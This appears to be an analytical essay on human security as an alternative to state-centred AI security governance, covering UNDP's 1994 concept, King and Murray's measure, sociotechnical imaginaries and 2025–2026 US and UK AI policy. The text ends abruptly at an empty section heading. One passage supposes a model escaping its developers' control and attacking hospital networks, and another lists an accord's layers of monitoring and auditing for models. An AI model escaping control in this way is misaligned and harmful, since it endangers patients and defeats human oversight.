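# Human security as an alternative frame for AI security governance

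## Human security: origin, definition and measurement

Human security is an approach to security policy which holds that policy must protect individual people rather than states. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) popularized the term in 1994. Governments and scholars have since disagreed about which dangers it covers and who must act on them. Some critics of military accounts of the risks of artificial intelligence have now adopted the approach.

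Every claim about security implies what theorists call a referent object, the thing whose safety is at stake, such as a state, a person or humanity. In national security the referent object is the state, and policy protects its territory, institutions and power, chiefly against other states and armed groups. Human security, as Gilder defines it in *Human Security*, moves the referent object from the state to the individual and widens the view of what can make someone insecure. The two changes go together because a state can be safe while the people inside it are not. In *Rethinking Human Security*, King and Murray (2002) point out that secure borders do not guarantee anyone enough food, health care, political freedom or safety from crime.

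Calling something a security matter also gives it higher priority. Securitization is the process by which politicians, officials or campaigners persuade an audience to treat an issue as a grave threat that justifies exceptional measures. For example, a government that presents the arrival of refugees as a danger to the nation can send soldiers instead of civilian officials, whether or not the danger is real. The people who developed the idea of human security wanted hunger and disease to be treated with some of the same urgency.

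### The 1994 report

Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist who launched UNDP's Human Development Report Office in 1989–90, brought the term "human security" into wide use. Haq held that people are both the purpose of economic development and its main means. According to Gasper (2020), in *Human Security*, Haq came to see this argument as incomplete while working at the UN in New York as the post-Cold War world took shape, because it dealt with what poor people lacked and too little with the forces that could destroy the lives they had.

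The concept of human security appeared in UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994*, which equated security with people rather than territories, and with development rather than arms. The chapter that set out the idea, *New dimensions of human security*, began with Einstein's remark that atomic energy had changed everything, and called for another change in thinking, "from nuclear security to human security".

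UNDP made its case for human security at a favourable moment. The superpowers' nuclear confrontation had ended, and by UNDP's count world military spending had fallen by 3.6 per cent a year since 1987. UNDP proposed using the expected savings, known as the peace dividend, for a global human security fund and a "20:20 compact" under which 20 per cent of national budgets and 20 per cent of foreign aid would go to human development. It also called for an Economic Security Council, which does not exist. The scheme as a whole assumed that governments would redirect the money they saved on their militaries.

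In UNDP's view, the worst dangers of 1994 came from inside countries. It listed states already in deep crisis, including Afghanistan, Angola, Haiti and Sudan, and attributed their troubles mainly to poverty and to repression by their own governments. It said more weapons would only deepen the deprivation.

UNDP took its two slogans, "freedom from want" and "freedom from fear", from the four essential freedoms Franklin Roosevelt named in 1941. Harry Truman told the General Assembly in October 1946 that the search for lasting peace rested on those four freedoms (Truman Library, 1946). Eleanor Roosevelt then carried the phrase "freedom from fear and want" into the preamble of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as the National WWII Museum's *The Four Freedoms* recounts. By 1994, the meaning of freedom from fear had shifted. In the passage that the human rights scholar Asbjørn Eide quotes,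 Franklin Roosevelt's freedom from fear means disarmament so thorough that no nation could attack another. UNDP's version also covers a person's fear of a violent husband, a gang or the police.

The term "human security" was in use before UNDP adopted it. The physicist Niels Bohr used it in a 1950 open letter, and U Thant, then UN Secretary-General, used it in a 1971 statement. *The Concept of Human Security Before the 1994 Human Development Report* compares these two uses with UNDP's and finds them narrower.

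UNDP's definition of human security has two parts. People should be safe from chronic dangers, among them hunger, disease and repression, and they should also have protection when something sudden and harmful upsets their everyday lives. A village that has never had clean water faces a chronic threat, while a family that loses its savings overnight in a banking collapse suffers a sudden disruption and may have been comfortable the day before. The second part of the definition separates human security from a plain concern with poverty, because it makes the risk of losing something a problem in its own right.

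UNDP then sorted the threats under seven headings:

- Economic security is an assured basic income. A farm labourer who loses the only work in the district, with no public benefit to fall back on, does not have it.
- Food security means being able to get food and pay for it. A family can go hungry beside a full market if prices double.
- Health security covers medical care, safe water and protection from disease; a cholera outbreak in a town without a clinic is a failure of it.
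- Environmental security concerns pollution and natural hazards, for instance a flood that strips a valley of its topsoil.
- Personal security is safety from physical violence, whoever commits it. Domestic abuse counts as much as a foreign army.
- Community security protects a group's language, customs and safety from ethnic attack, as when settlers drive an indigenous people off its land.
- Political security is respect for basic rights. Police who hold a newspaper editor without trial violate it.

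These headings overlap, and a failure under one tends to spread to others. GDRC's *Human Security*, a summary of the list by the Global Development Research Center, likens this spread to "an angry typhoon". A drought can begin as an environmental problem, then empty the granaries, push families into debt and lead to fighting over wells. For this reason, Gasper reads the list as a checklist of values at risk that was never meant to give each heading its own department. Gasper and Gómez (2014), in *Evolution of Thinking and Research on Human and Personal Security 1994-2013*, add that the threats interact, so their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

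Political security is the part of human security hardest to reconcile with older ideas of security. In national security, the state is both the protector and what needs protecting, but it is often the source of the threats that political security covers.

### Violence alone, or poverty and disease as well

The concept's seven headings cover most of the things that can go wrong in a person's life, and its supporters soon disagreed over whether it should be so broad. Gasper calls the narrow version "Canadian" and the broad one "Japanese" or "U.N.", after their sponsors. The narrow version covers violent threats to people's bodies and sometimes their property, while the broad version keeps the whole 1994 list. Canada's part in the campaign against landmines shows the appeal of the narrow version. A mine can take a farmer's leg years after a war has ended, when no state is under attack, and a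 treaty can help prevent such injuries.

Defenders of the broad version point out that hunger, disease and natural disasters kill far more people than war, genocide and terrorism combined. This is a strong reason to spend money on hunger and disease, but a weaker reason to classify them with war as insecurity. Defenders of the narrow version have a point that doing so limits research, because if poverty is insecurity by definition, nobody can ask whether poverty causes insecurity. *What Is Human Security?*, an introduction that distinguishes the two versions, says the broad one has some use in advocacy but little in policy analysis, and notes that UNDP's 1994 conception has rarely guided a research programme.

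Narrow and broad concepts of human security differ less in practice than on paper, because even someone who cares only about violence has to study land, wages and disease to explain where it breaks out. Gasper thinks experience has confirmed this. The remaining dispute is about the goal, namely whether a government that ends a civil war but leaves its people starving has made them secure.

### The Commission of 2003 and the resolution of 2012

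The Commission on Human Security, an independent body that grew out of the UN's Millennium Summit of 2000, tried to give the broad version of human security a clearer focus. Its chairs were Sadako Ogata, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, and the economist Amartya Sen. *Human Security Now* (2003), the Commission's report, defined the aim as protecting "the vital core of all human lives", which consists of survival, livelihood and dignity, in ways that enhance freedom and fulfilment. The Commission did not draw up a full list of the core's contents. Gasper explains that it left much of this to reasoned and legitimate debate within each political community.

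The Commission also paired protection with empowerment. Protection shields people from dangers they cannot control alone, such as an epidemic or a market crash. Empowerment builds their ability to cope and to take part in decisions, for instance through schooling. Without empowerment, human security could turn into a programme that officials run for passive recipients. In his earlier work on famine, Sen had similarly asked what a particular person could obtain, given work, prices, law and custom, while others asked how much food a country held.

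Governments took longer to agree. An *Editor's Note* on the concept records that many outside the West suspected rich countries would use human security as a pretext for interfering in poorer ones. The responsibility to protect, a doctrine governments endorsed in 2005, was an obvious target of this suspicion. It allows international action, with force as a last resort, when a state fails to protect its population from genocide and similar crimes.

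The General Assembly responded on 10 September 2012 with resolution 66/290, adopted by consensus. UN News (2012) reported that Jordan's representative, who introduced the draft on behalf of Japan and a group of states called the Human Security Network, said it distinguished human security from the responsibility to protect. The resolution, formally titled *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security* (UN General Assembly, 2012), adopted the broad version of the concept. It states that all individuals are entitled to freedom from fear and freedom from want, and it gives economic and social rights equal weight with civil and political ones.

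The text is conservative about who must act. Human security "does not replace State security" and "does not entail the threat or the use of force or coercive measures". Governments keep the primary responsibility for the survival, livelihood and dignity of their citizens, and other countries and international bodies help at a government's request, with full respect for sovereignty. States take on no new legal obligations. Even projects funded by the UN's human security trust fund need the recipient state's consent.

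These clauses look like concessions made to reach consensus, and they were considerable. The UN General Assembly made people the referent object of security but left the state as their protector, so a person threatened by their own government gains a statement of entitlement but no outside remedy. The wording also leaves the position of refugees and migrants unclear, a smaller gap, because the entitlement belongs to "all individuals" but governments' duty extends only to "their citizens". Two decades after the 1994 report, E-International Relations' *Human Security at Twenty* judged that national security was still the dominant framework and that human security had failed to contest it. Resolution 66/290 supports that judgement, though the Assembly would have been very unlikely to pass a text intended to displace state security.

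### Too vague to use?

The best-known criticism of the concept came earlier. In *Human Security*, the political scientist Roland Paris (2001) called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". He argued that scholars cannot apply a concept that runs from bodily safety to psychological well-being, since almost any hardship would count as insecurity, and that a concept that includes every goal does not help policymakers choose between them. He also placed it in a series of similar terms, including common, cooperative and comprehensive security, that were meant to broaden thinking beyond the military defence of territory.

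He proposed keeping the term only as a label for a field of research. He sorted security studies by whose security is at stake and whether the threats are military. Traditional national security covers military threats to states. Human security covers threats to societies, groups and individuals, whether military or non-military. Civil war and ethnic killing belong to a separate category, "intrastate security", so much of what the narrow version of human security focuses on falls outside his definition.

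UNDP later supplied some evidence for the complaint. Its 2014 Human Development Report covered much the same ground as the 1994 report, but Gasper notes that UNDP avoided committing to the term "human security" because others had stretched it so far. Gasper defends human security as "a sort of Esperanto" between specialists in health, conflict, trade and climate, who otherwise would not ask how their subjects affect each other. That may be so, but a common language does not settle whether a minister should spend money on vaccines or police cars.

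To make the concept less vague, the political scientist Gary King and the health measurement specialist Christopher Murray define human security as the number of years of future life that a person can expect to spend outside "generalized poverty". A person is in generalized poverty when they fall below a minimum threshold in any key domain of well-being, so a high income does not offset political imprisonment. Researchers using this definition also do not have to decide how much schooling is worth how much health.

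King and Murray write the measure as an integral. As a sum over future years it reads:

Years of human security = Σ S(t) × [1 − P(t)]

Here S(t) is the probability that the person is alive in year t, and P(t) is the probability that, if alive, they are in generalized poverty that year. The product is the probability that they are alive and above every threshold. Researchers can multiply each term by a discount factor to give distant years less weight, though King and Murray prefer to weight the far future equally, or nearly equally, with the near future.

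Take an invented person and, to keep the sum short, only three future years:

| Year | Chance of being alive | Chance of being above all thresholds, if alive | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Total | 2.65 years | | 1.79 years |

This person can expect to live 2.65 of the three years and to spend 1.79 of them in human security. A clinic that raised the chance of surviving to year 3 from 0.80 to 0.90 would add 0.05 years of human security (0.10 × 0.50). A cash payment that raised the year-3 chance of being above the thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70 would add 0.16 years (0.80 × 0.20). If the two cost the same, the payment is better value. Paris said the concept of human security could not produce this kind of ranking.

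King and Murray measure a population's human security as the average number of years its members can expect to live outside "generalized poverty". If half the people can expect 25 such years and the other half 35, the figure is 30. Events that affect governments or institutions, such as the loss of a province or the fall of a cabinet, count only if they change somebody's prospects. The measure also excludes people not yet born, which conflicts with frameworks concerned with humanity's survival.

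King and Murray's formula does not specify which domains to measure. They suggest income, health, education, political freedom and democracy, and admit that others could argue for a different list. Theirs has no separate domain for violence, which is a large omission for a concept that promised freedom from fear. Violence counts only when it kills someone or pushes them below the threshold in another domain, so a family that lives through months of shelling unhurt, fed and still able to vote can score as secure.

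The thresholds are also unsettled. For income, King and Murray adopt the World Bank's poverty line of the time, $365 a year in 1985 international dollars (a unit that adjusts for what money buys in each country), and concede that any such line is arbitrary. For schooling, they suggest five or six years; for democracy, the right to vote in at least one free and fair election that matters to the person's life. Health is scored from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), with the threshold at 0.25. Severe depression scores about 0.6, which is above the threshold. Quadriplegia scores about 0.2, so a quadriplegic person has no years of human security, and a treatment that doubled their remaining lifespan would add nothing to the total unless it also raised them above the threshold. All thresholds work this way, so helping a destitute person earn slightly more also adds nothing if they remain below the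 poverty line.

The measure also poses a data problem. Suppose 20 per cent of a population fall below the income line and 20 per cent below the schooling line. The share in generalized poverty on these two counts is 20 per cent if they are the same people and 40 per cent if they are all different people. National averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, so the measure needs surveys that record every domain for the same individual, as well as forecasts.

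King and Murray also define a subjective version of human security, which uses a person's own thresholds for deprivation and own estimate of its likelihood. Their example is car workers in Detroit who face unemployment. These workers are secure by the global income threshold but insecure by their own, which is much higher.

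## How security came to be imagined as global: Clark Miller's account

Whether the Detroit car workers in King and Murray's example count as secure depends on who sets the threshold, the researchers or the workers. Someone also has to decide what belongs on any list of threats. For dangers that cross borders, governments have often left that decision to international expert agencies. Clark Miller, a scholar of science and public policy, studies how such agencies came to shape ideas of security. His chapter "Globalizing Security" appeared in Jasanoff and Kim's *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), a collection of case studies built around the concept of the sociotechnical imaginary.

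### Visions with institutions behind them

Sheila Jasanoff, who originated the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries and developed it with Sang-Hyun Kim, defines them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions draw on shared ideas of a social order that science and technology can help create and that will in turn support more science and technology. An inventor's private dream does not qualify because nobody else holds it. Millions of people may share a popular film's vision of robots, but it is not institutionally stabilized because no ministry or budget supports it. Public performance includes speeches, demonstrations and opening ceremonies that act out the vision.

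Security fits this definition a little awkwardly, since nobody desires a threat. The desirable future is one in which somebody sees the danger coming, for example through a network of missile-warning radars, and has the means to stop it. The people who run the radars then gain a say in what counts as danger.

Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, an introduction to the concept from Jasanoff's field of science and technology studies, distinguishes imaginaries from problem frames and policy agendas, which are more explicit, more tied to a single issue and more politically accountable. Human security is a frame by that test, because it has a definition and a UN resolution, and governments can object to it in the General Assembly. The belief that specialists can measure what endangers people everywhere and advise on the remedy is closer to an imaginary, and is harder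 for governments to challenge formally.

The same introduction describes how authority builds up. Imagined futures help justify new spending on science, and scientific advances then reaffirm the state's standing as a responsible steward of the public good. If a government pays for flood forecasting and a forecast saves a town, the next forecasting budget will be easier to pass, and the forecasters will have more influence over where people may build houses.

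### Origin, embedding, resistance, extension

*Jasanoff, Sheila and Sang-Hyun Kim (eds), Dreamscapes of Modernity*, a review for the British Society for Literature and Science, sets out the four phases that Jasanoff suggests imaginaries pass through.

Imaginaries originate among elite groups. The book's example is Cecil Rhodes, whose personal vision for South Africa combined mining, agriculture and an architecture that kept people apart.

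Embedding attaches the vision to tangible things and cultural goods. Rhodes's ideas became part of the infrastructure of the twentieth-century racist state. In Rwanda after the genocide, Paul Kagame made information technology central to reconstruction, and when a telecentre opened, schoolchildren sang and put on a skit about how computers would transform their lives. Embedding probably matters most for authority, because a vision with buildings and salaried staff no longer depends on one person's ability to persuade.

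Resistance often follows, though not always. In Austria it went so far that keeping certain technologies out became part of the national identity.

Extension is the spread of the settled vision to new places. Jasanoff holds that the vision must be embedded again in the local political culture before it becomes established there.

The scheme is a useful guide to what to look for, but it doesn't explain well why one vision wins. Its phases describe visions that lasted long enough to have a history, and a fair test would include some that failed. The BSLS review also criticizes the contributors for paying little attention to how people absorb a vision. The Rwandan chapter, for example, reports the children's performance but does not discuss its content. The review also finds the concept ambiguous. The philosopher Charles Taylor used "social imaginary" for the tacit common sense of an age, which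 shapes even its opponents' thinking, and Jasanoff and Kim leave it unclear whether theirs goes that deep. The difference matters for security because campaigners can offer people an alternative to an official vision they merely accept, but if that vision has become common sense, the campaigners probably share it.

### Three expert agencies

Most of the book's chapters are organized along national lines. Miller's chapter, subtitled "Science and the Transformation of Contemporary Political Imagination", is one of two that BSLS describes as dealing with global imaginaries, and the other concerns disease. Miller has also been associate director of the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), and his profile there outlines a related project on the "epistemic constitution of global security", meaning the part that organized knowledge plays in making security global. The project compares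 how three agencies developed: the International Monetary Fund, the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It starts with their creation after the Second World War and ends with the protests against globalization around the year 2000.

The agencies' routine work suggests how this can happen. A fever in one village can come to be seen as part of an epidemic that threatens everyone once a clinic reports it under a standard disease code, a health ministry passes the report on, and staff in Geneva compare it with reports from forty other countries. Atomic energy inspectors do something similar when they check a country's uranium against its declared stocks, and so do International Monetary Fund economists when they judge that one country's debts endanger its neighbours. In each case, the agency applies a common measure to something that already exists locally, which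 gives it the standing to say when a local problem has become a global one.

This only partly weakens the idea that each nation looks after its own security. Inspectors need a state's permission to enter, and health officials in Geneva depend on what ministries choose to report. Governments also keep control of their borders, hospitals and police. Most of the power to act on a threat therefore stays national even though knowledge of it is international, much as in the 2012 resolution on human security.

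The 1994 concept of human security also came from international agencies. UNDP changed whose safety the figures measured, but international officials and their advisers still chose the figures. This was a smaller change than the slogan "people rather than territories" suggests.

Miller is interested in expert agencies but also worries about them. He coordinates an initiative on the knowledge behind decisions of planetary significance, which, according to CSPO, ultimately aims to avert major failures in how experts identify problems and weigh evidence at the global scale. CSPO blames such failures for tens of thousands of deaths in recent decades and for a crisis of trust in international governance. The death toll is hard to check because CSPO does not name the failures. The point about trust holds without that figure, because an agency whose authority rests on knowledge loses more from a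 bad mistake than an elected government does.

### Rival stories about AI

Applying Jasanoff's phases to AI goes beyond Miller's argument, but the history fits them fairly well. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, trace today's fears of superhuman AI to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "intelligence explosion" in which machines repeatedly improve themselves. Writers such as Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later popularized the idea. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, was a form of embedding because it turned a broad worry about powerful machines into a specific threshold. Developers who used more than 10²⁶ computing operations had obligations under the order.

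AI policy also shows something close to what Jasanoff calls extension, in which a vision is embedded again in new soil. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite earlier work by Bareis and Katzenbach on AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. Officials in all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but the plans they built on that premise differed with each country's politics, culture and economy.

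For the resistance phase, Oldenburg and Papyshev's own study is more useful. They compared three groups with sharply different views of AI risk and chose one manifesto-like text for each:

- For those who fear human extinction, they used *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organization that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.
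- For accelerationists, who want AI development freed from restraint, they used *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.
- For critical scholars, who study present harms such as surveillance and racial bias, they used the research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

They ask four sets of questions about each text: what future it describes, which social groups win or lose, what part science and technology play, and whether people can still change course.

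The answers differ most over who should have a say. MIRI wants governments to coordinate worldwide and build an "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen trusts entrepreneurs and markets, and dismisses many of his critics as Luddites or communists. Only DAIR comes close to letting the people at risk define the risk. It wants marginalized communities to help decide what researchers build, and to be able to refuse a system altogether.

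Oldenburg and Papyshev also conclude that the three camps share a kind of determinism, since each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This finding is less convincing, because nearly every warning, including a doctor's, takes the form "Unless we act, this will happen." MIRI would also have no reason to ask for an off switch if it thought the outcome was settled. The charge fits Andreessen better, since he treats markets and technology as the only way to prosperity.

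Three texts also cannot represent three movements, and DAIR's is a statement about how to do research, so it is odd to compare it with two arguments about the fate of humanity. Bakiner, whose work they also summarize, analysed a larger sample of 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act and found that different kinds of stakeholder framed their concerns about AI in distinct ways.

None of the three texts makes the state the thing to protect. MIRI is concerned with humanity, Andreessen with growth and DAIR with marginalized communities. The state-centred frame appears only when Oldenburg and Papyshev turn to government policy. A 2025 US executive order treats AI as a race for global leadership, and Russia's strategy is to gain independence from Western platforms. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not explain how ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route.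 Their study therefore shows that certain visions and policies resemble each other, but it does not cover embedding, the process by which a vision would acquire its authority.

Research on war and technology has a similar gap. In *Interrogating the imaginary turn*, Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts (2026) review a fast-growing literature on the imaginaries of AI, drones, tanks and space rockets. They identify three traditions behind it: social imaginaries in Taylor's sense, sociotechnical imaginaries in Jasanoff's, and security imaginaries. In an early example of the third, *The Security Imaginary*, Pretorius (2008) used the idea to explore why weapons and strategies come to look alike across the world, at a time when more and more countries were copying the American model of military reform. Biegon and colleagues argue that scholars have adopted the word "imaginary" before settling what it means,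 and have paid too little attention to method. The criticism also applies to Oldenburg and Papyshev. They set out their questions, but another reader could answer them differently, and they offer no check on that.

Talk of ethics does not settle the question of authority either. Malmio (2025), in *Imagining the Impossible*, a thesis on AI, security and social sustainability, concludes that political motives and interests of power run through the ethical claims in visions of AI. In her case study of Project Maven, a US military AI programme, she treats ethics as both an enabler and a constraint.

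### Who gets to name a threat

People who call something a security matter can decide what the threat is in at least four quite different ways. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to look for fraud, and the system wrongly stops some people's payments.

In the traditional approach, defence and intelligence officials identify threats, often using secret information, and the threat may justify setting ordinary rules aside. These officials would take an interest if a foreign state hacked the system, but the stopped payments would not concern them.

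A wider approach adds more dangers to the list and brings in other specialists, such as doctors, economists and climate scientists, who mostly work through ordinary policy. A statistician, for example, could measure how often the system errs and report a threat to economic security. UNDP's version of human security mostly takes this approach.

Scholars of securitization are more suspicious, and ask what calling something a threat allows a government to do. If ministers called welfare fraud a danger to the nation, these scholars would examine which protections for claimants the ministers then removed, and might want the issue returned to normal politics.

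The remaining approach treats the claimants' own knowledge as evidence of what the danger is. They might say that the error rate matters less than things no official had thought to count, such as the rent they missed, the phone line nobody answered, or the fear that now stops them from applying for help.

Human security could follow the wider approach or the claimants' one, and its usual language does not show which, since "people-centred" can mean that experts study people. For claimants to define threats themselves, they would first have to know that an AI system had judged them. They would also need time, money and somewhere to take their account, and officials there would need the power to change what the government measures. DAIR's rules, as Oldenburg and Papyshev quote them, provide for much of this. Community collaborators take part from the first idea to publication, and researchers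 should pay them for it. But DAIR is a research institute that adopted these rules by choice, while a welfare office would need a law and a budget line to do the same.

Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer what they call pragmatic governance, which judges AI by observable outcomes and revises the rules as evidence comes in. This would catch errors that fixed categories miss. But someone still has to choose which outcomes to observe, and in the welfare case most of the dispute is about that choice.

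Giving affected people this authority creates problems. They may disagree with one another, as parents and pupils might over cameras in a school. A frightened majority may also name its neighbours, most obviously refugees, as the threat, so the approach needs rights that a local vote cannot remove. People also can't see some of the dangers they are exposed to. Nobody can tell from daily experience whether an AI model would help a stranger make a dangerous pathogen, so biologists have to find out through controlled tests. Residents can still have a say in how much of that risk is acceptable and who should bear it, provided the biologists publish enough for them to judge.

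## The case against state-centred and military accounts of AI risk

Governments arrange some of those controlled tests themselves, often citing national security as the reason. In the state-centred frame, the state is both what AI policy must protect and the main protector. Critics sometimes underestimate the arguments for this frame, and they disagree about what is wrong with it.

### What speaks for the state-centred frame

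AI gives hostile states new weapons. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that the AI company Anthropic revealed its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in existing software, which an attacker could use to break into sensitive systems. Anthropic and the US government at first restricted access to the model, but AI experts soon realized that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar models or would have them shortly.

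A household can't defend itself against an AI-enabled cyberattack, and a small clinic can do little more. A government has spies who may learn of an attack in advance, money for repairs and the legal power to order them. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 uses some of this capacity. It authorizes the National Security Agency to decide which models are advanced enough to need review, and sets up a voluntary process for developers to submit them before release. According to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence. If this help keeps a hospital open, its patients benefit whichever theory of security the order rests on.

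The military version of the frame goes further. A second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), on a memorandum Trump signed that June, promises "technological overmatch against every adversary" and faster adoption of AI by soldiers and intelligence officers. It also says that AI can help armed forces reduce harm to civilians, but this account makes civilians' safety depend on an army's strength and restraint.

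Rivalry harms even the state that leads. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, October 2026) reported that the president refused to cooperate despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. If a model escapes its developers' control and attacks hospital networks, Chinese and American patients are both at risk, and officials who don't talk to each other will be slower to warn them.

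The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, raises a different difficulty. Trump and leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
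- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The accord described in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, singles out risks that a defence ministry would recognize, but leaves companies to protect people from them. It creates no new legal requirements. Basu calls it a formalization of industry self-regulation, and Trump described it as "morally binding". This weakens the argument for state-centred security based on state capacity, because a government's legal power protects nobody while the government declines to use it.

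### How state-centred are the policy texts?

These American documents don't show that governments everywhere think about AI in this way. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested a similar question with official texts from the EU, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025. They recorded which terms appeared together within a fifteen-word window that moved along each text. They then scored each pair on a scale where 0 means that the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they only ever appear together.

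In the EU texts, the word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" (0.52), followed by "security" (0.32). In the American texts, it was "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. Only the Chinese texts fit the state-centred frame well, though "rights/interests" scored almost as high in them as "stability".

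The American result is weak because "robustness" appeared in only fifteen windows, which is what a single mention would produce, since a fifteen-word window passes over each word fifteen times. The EU result is much stronger, with "health" appearing in 975 windows, or roughly 65 mentions. The American texts also include President Biden's revoked executive order, and the period ends before Trump's directives of 2026. The study is therefore good evidence that the EU regulates AI largely as a matter of people's health and rights, but it doesn't reliably show current American policy.

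Guo and Zhang also argue that countries fail to coordinate because they are regulating different things under the same name, and that this undercuts explanations based on rivalry. But the two explanations are compatible, because the United States and China could agree on a definition of safety and still refuse to share test results.

### What human security would change

In the state-centred frame, the rural hospitals that the June order is meant to help count as critical infrastructure, and the harm to prevent is an attack that shuts them down. The human security frame starts with the patients, including those who are not citizens.

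A human security frame changes which harms count. Suppose a hospital has bought software that decides who sees a doctor first, and the software regularly underrates older women's symptoms. Some patients are less safe than before, even though nobody has attacked anything and every computer is working.

Human security also extends responsibility beyond cyber agencies. They are still needed to stop the attack, but correcting the software takes a hospital manager who checks its errors, a regulator who can order changes and a way for patients to complain.

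### A change of name in London

The British government had to choose between these kinds of harm when it revised the remit of its AI Safety Institute. When the institute was founded in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

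In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the UK's AI Security Institute would study. The institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The table below sorts these harms by UNDP's seven components of human security. Kyle mentioned bias only in general terms, so the specific forms of bias in the table are illustrations.

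| Component | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Fraud | Bias in hiring, lending or benefits |
| Food | None named | None named |
| Health | Chemical and biological weapons | Bias in diagnosis |
| Environmental | None named | None named |
| Personal | Child sexual abuse, weapons | Bias in policing |
| Community | None named | Bias against ethnic groups |
| Political | Cyberattacks on public institutions | Freedom of speech |

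Kyle also kept the risk that models themselves cause harm without any malicious user, which could fall under every heading.

The two columns of the table differ more in who causes harm than in who needs protection. The left column also covers harm to individuals, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice, and the institute's new criminal misuse team exists partly to protect people like her. The table therefore doesn't support the simple complaint that the state has replaced people as the thing to protect. The harm on the left comes mostly from criminals and hostile states, while the harm on the right often comes from an employer, bank, hospital or police force that uses AI lawfully and treats some people worse than others. The political row shows the sharpest difference, because the government is the victim in the left column and may be the culprit in the right.

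Kyle said the name had changed because the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous eighteen months, and the public expected such a body to deal with them. His department would address bias separately, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement, added that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That may describe how the staff spent their time, but it is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description of the job.

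The division of labour is reasonable in principle, since a specialist in pathogens may have no skill in auditing recruitment software. But the institute works with the leading AI companies to test new models, while the Fairness Innovation Challenge supports work on remedies for discrimination. Someone who wants to know whether a new model discriminates needs the testing as well as the remedies.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected to the narrower remit. In The Independent's article *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said it risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and that it was unclear whether there was still any plan to address them. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. His argument puts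 people first, though he does not use the term "human security".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organization critical of the industry, focused instead on the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She welcomed signs that the partnership might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence, but feared that superficial tests would declare those models safe. She also wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships, which the ministerial statement had presented as a strength. Restoring bias to the institute's remit, which would answer Birtwistle's complaint, would not address these concerns.

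### AI for human security

Other writers who use the term "human security" focus less on the dangers of AI than on how it could help protect people. Roff (2017), in *Advancing Human Security through Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three obstacles to this protection: threats are hard to foresee, responses are hard to plan quickly, and the people affected lack the means to respond. AI might help with all three. Roff reports that EMBERS, a forecasting system that combined sources such as tweets, satellite images and restaurant bookings, predicted major societal events up to eight days ahead with 94 per cent accuracy. Planning software could speed up the supply of peacekeeping missions, which the UN takes six to twelve months to deploy.

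Roff concedes that politics and tight budgets cause some of the UN's delays, and better scheduling software would not change how Security Council members vote. A forecast of unrest is also as useful to police who want to arrest the organizers as to an aid agency that wants to move medicine.

*AI For Human Security* (Corrigan, 2024) focuses on freedom from fear, and therefore on war, disasters, rights abuses and mass atrocities. The UN refugee agency's Project Jetson, for example, uses machine learning to predict where displaced people will go. Corrigan argues that in war, AI should be used "to avoid harm, not inflict it", for instance by recognizing hospitals and schools that an army must not strike.

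The rule is attractive but difficult to apply, because software that identifies what an army should spare also helps it decide what to hit. Corrigan mentions the Gospel, an AI system used in the bombardment of Gaza. Its defenders say it reduced civilian casualties, while its critics say there is no confirmed evidence of this and that it helped justify more bombing. Errors will also affect some populations more than others. Hospitals in African countries may look quite different from those in the developers' training images, so the software may protect people least in the places where they most need it.

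### Against the military race

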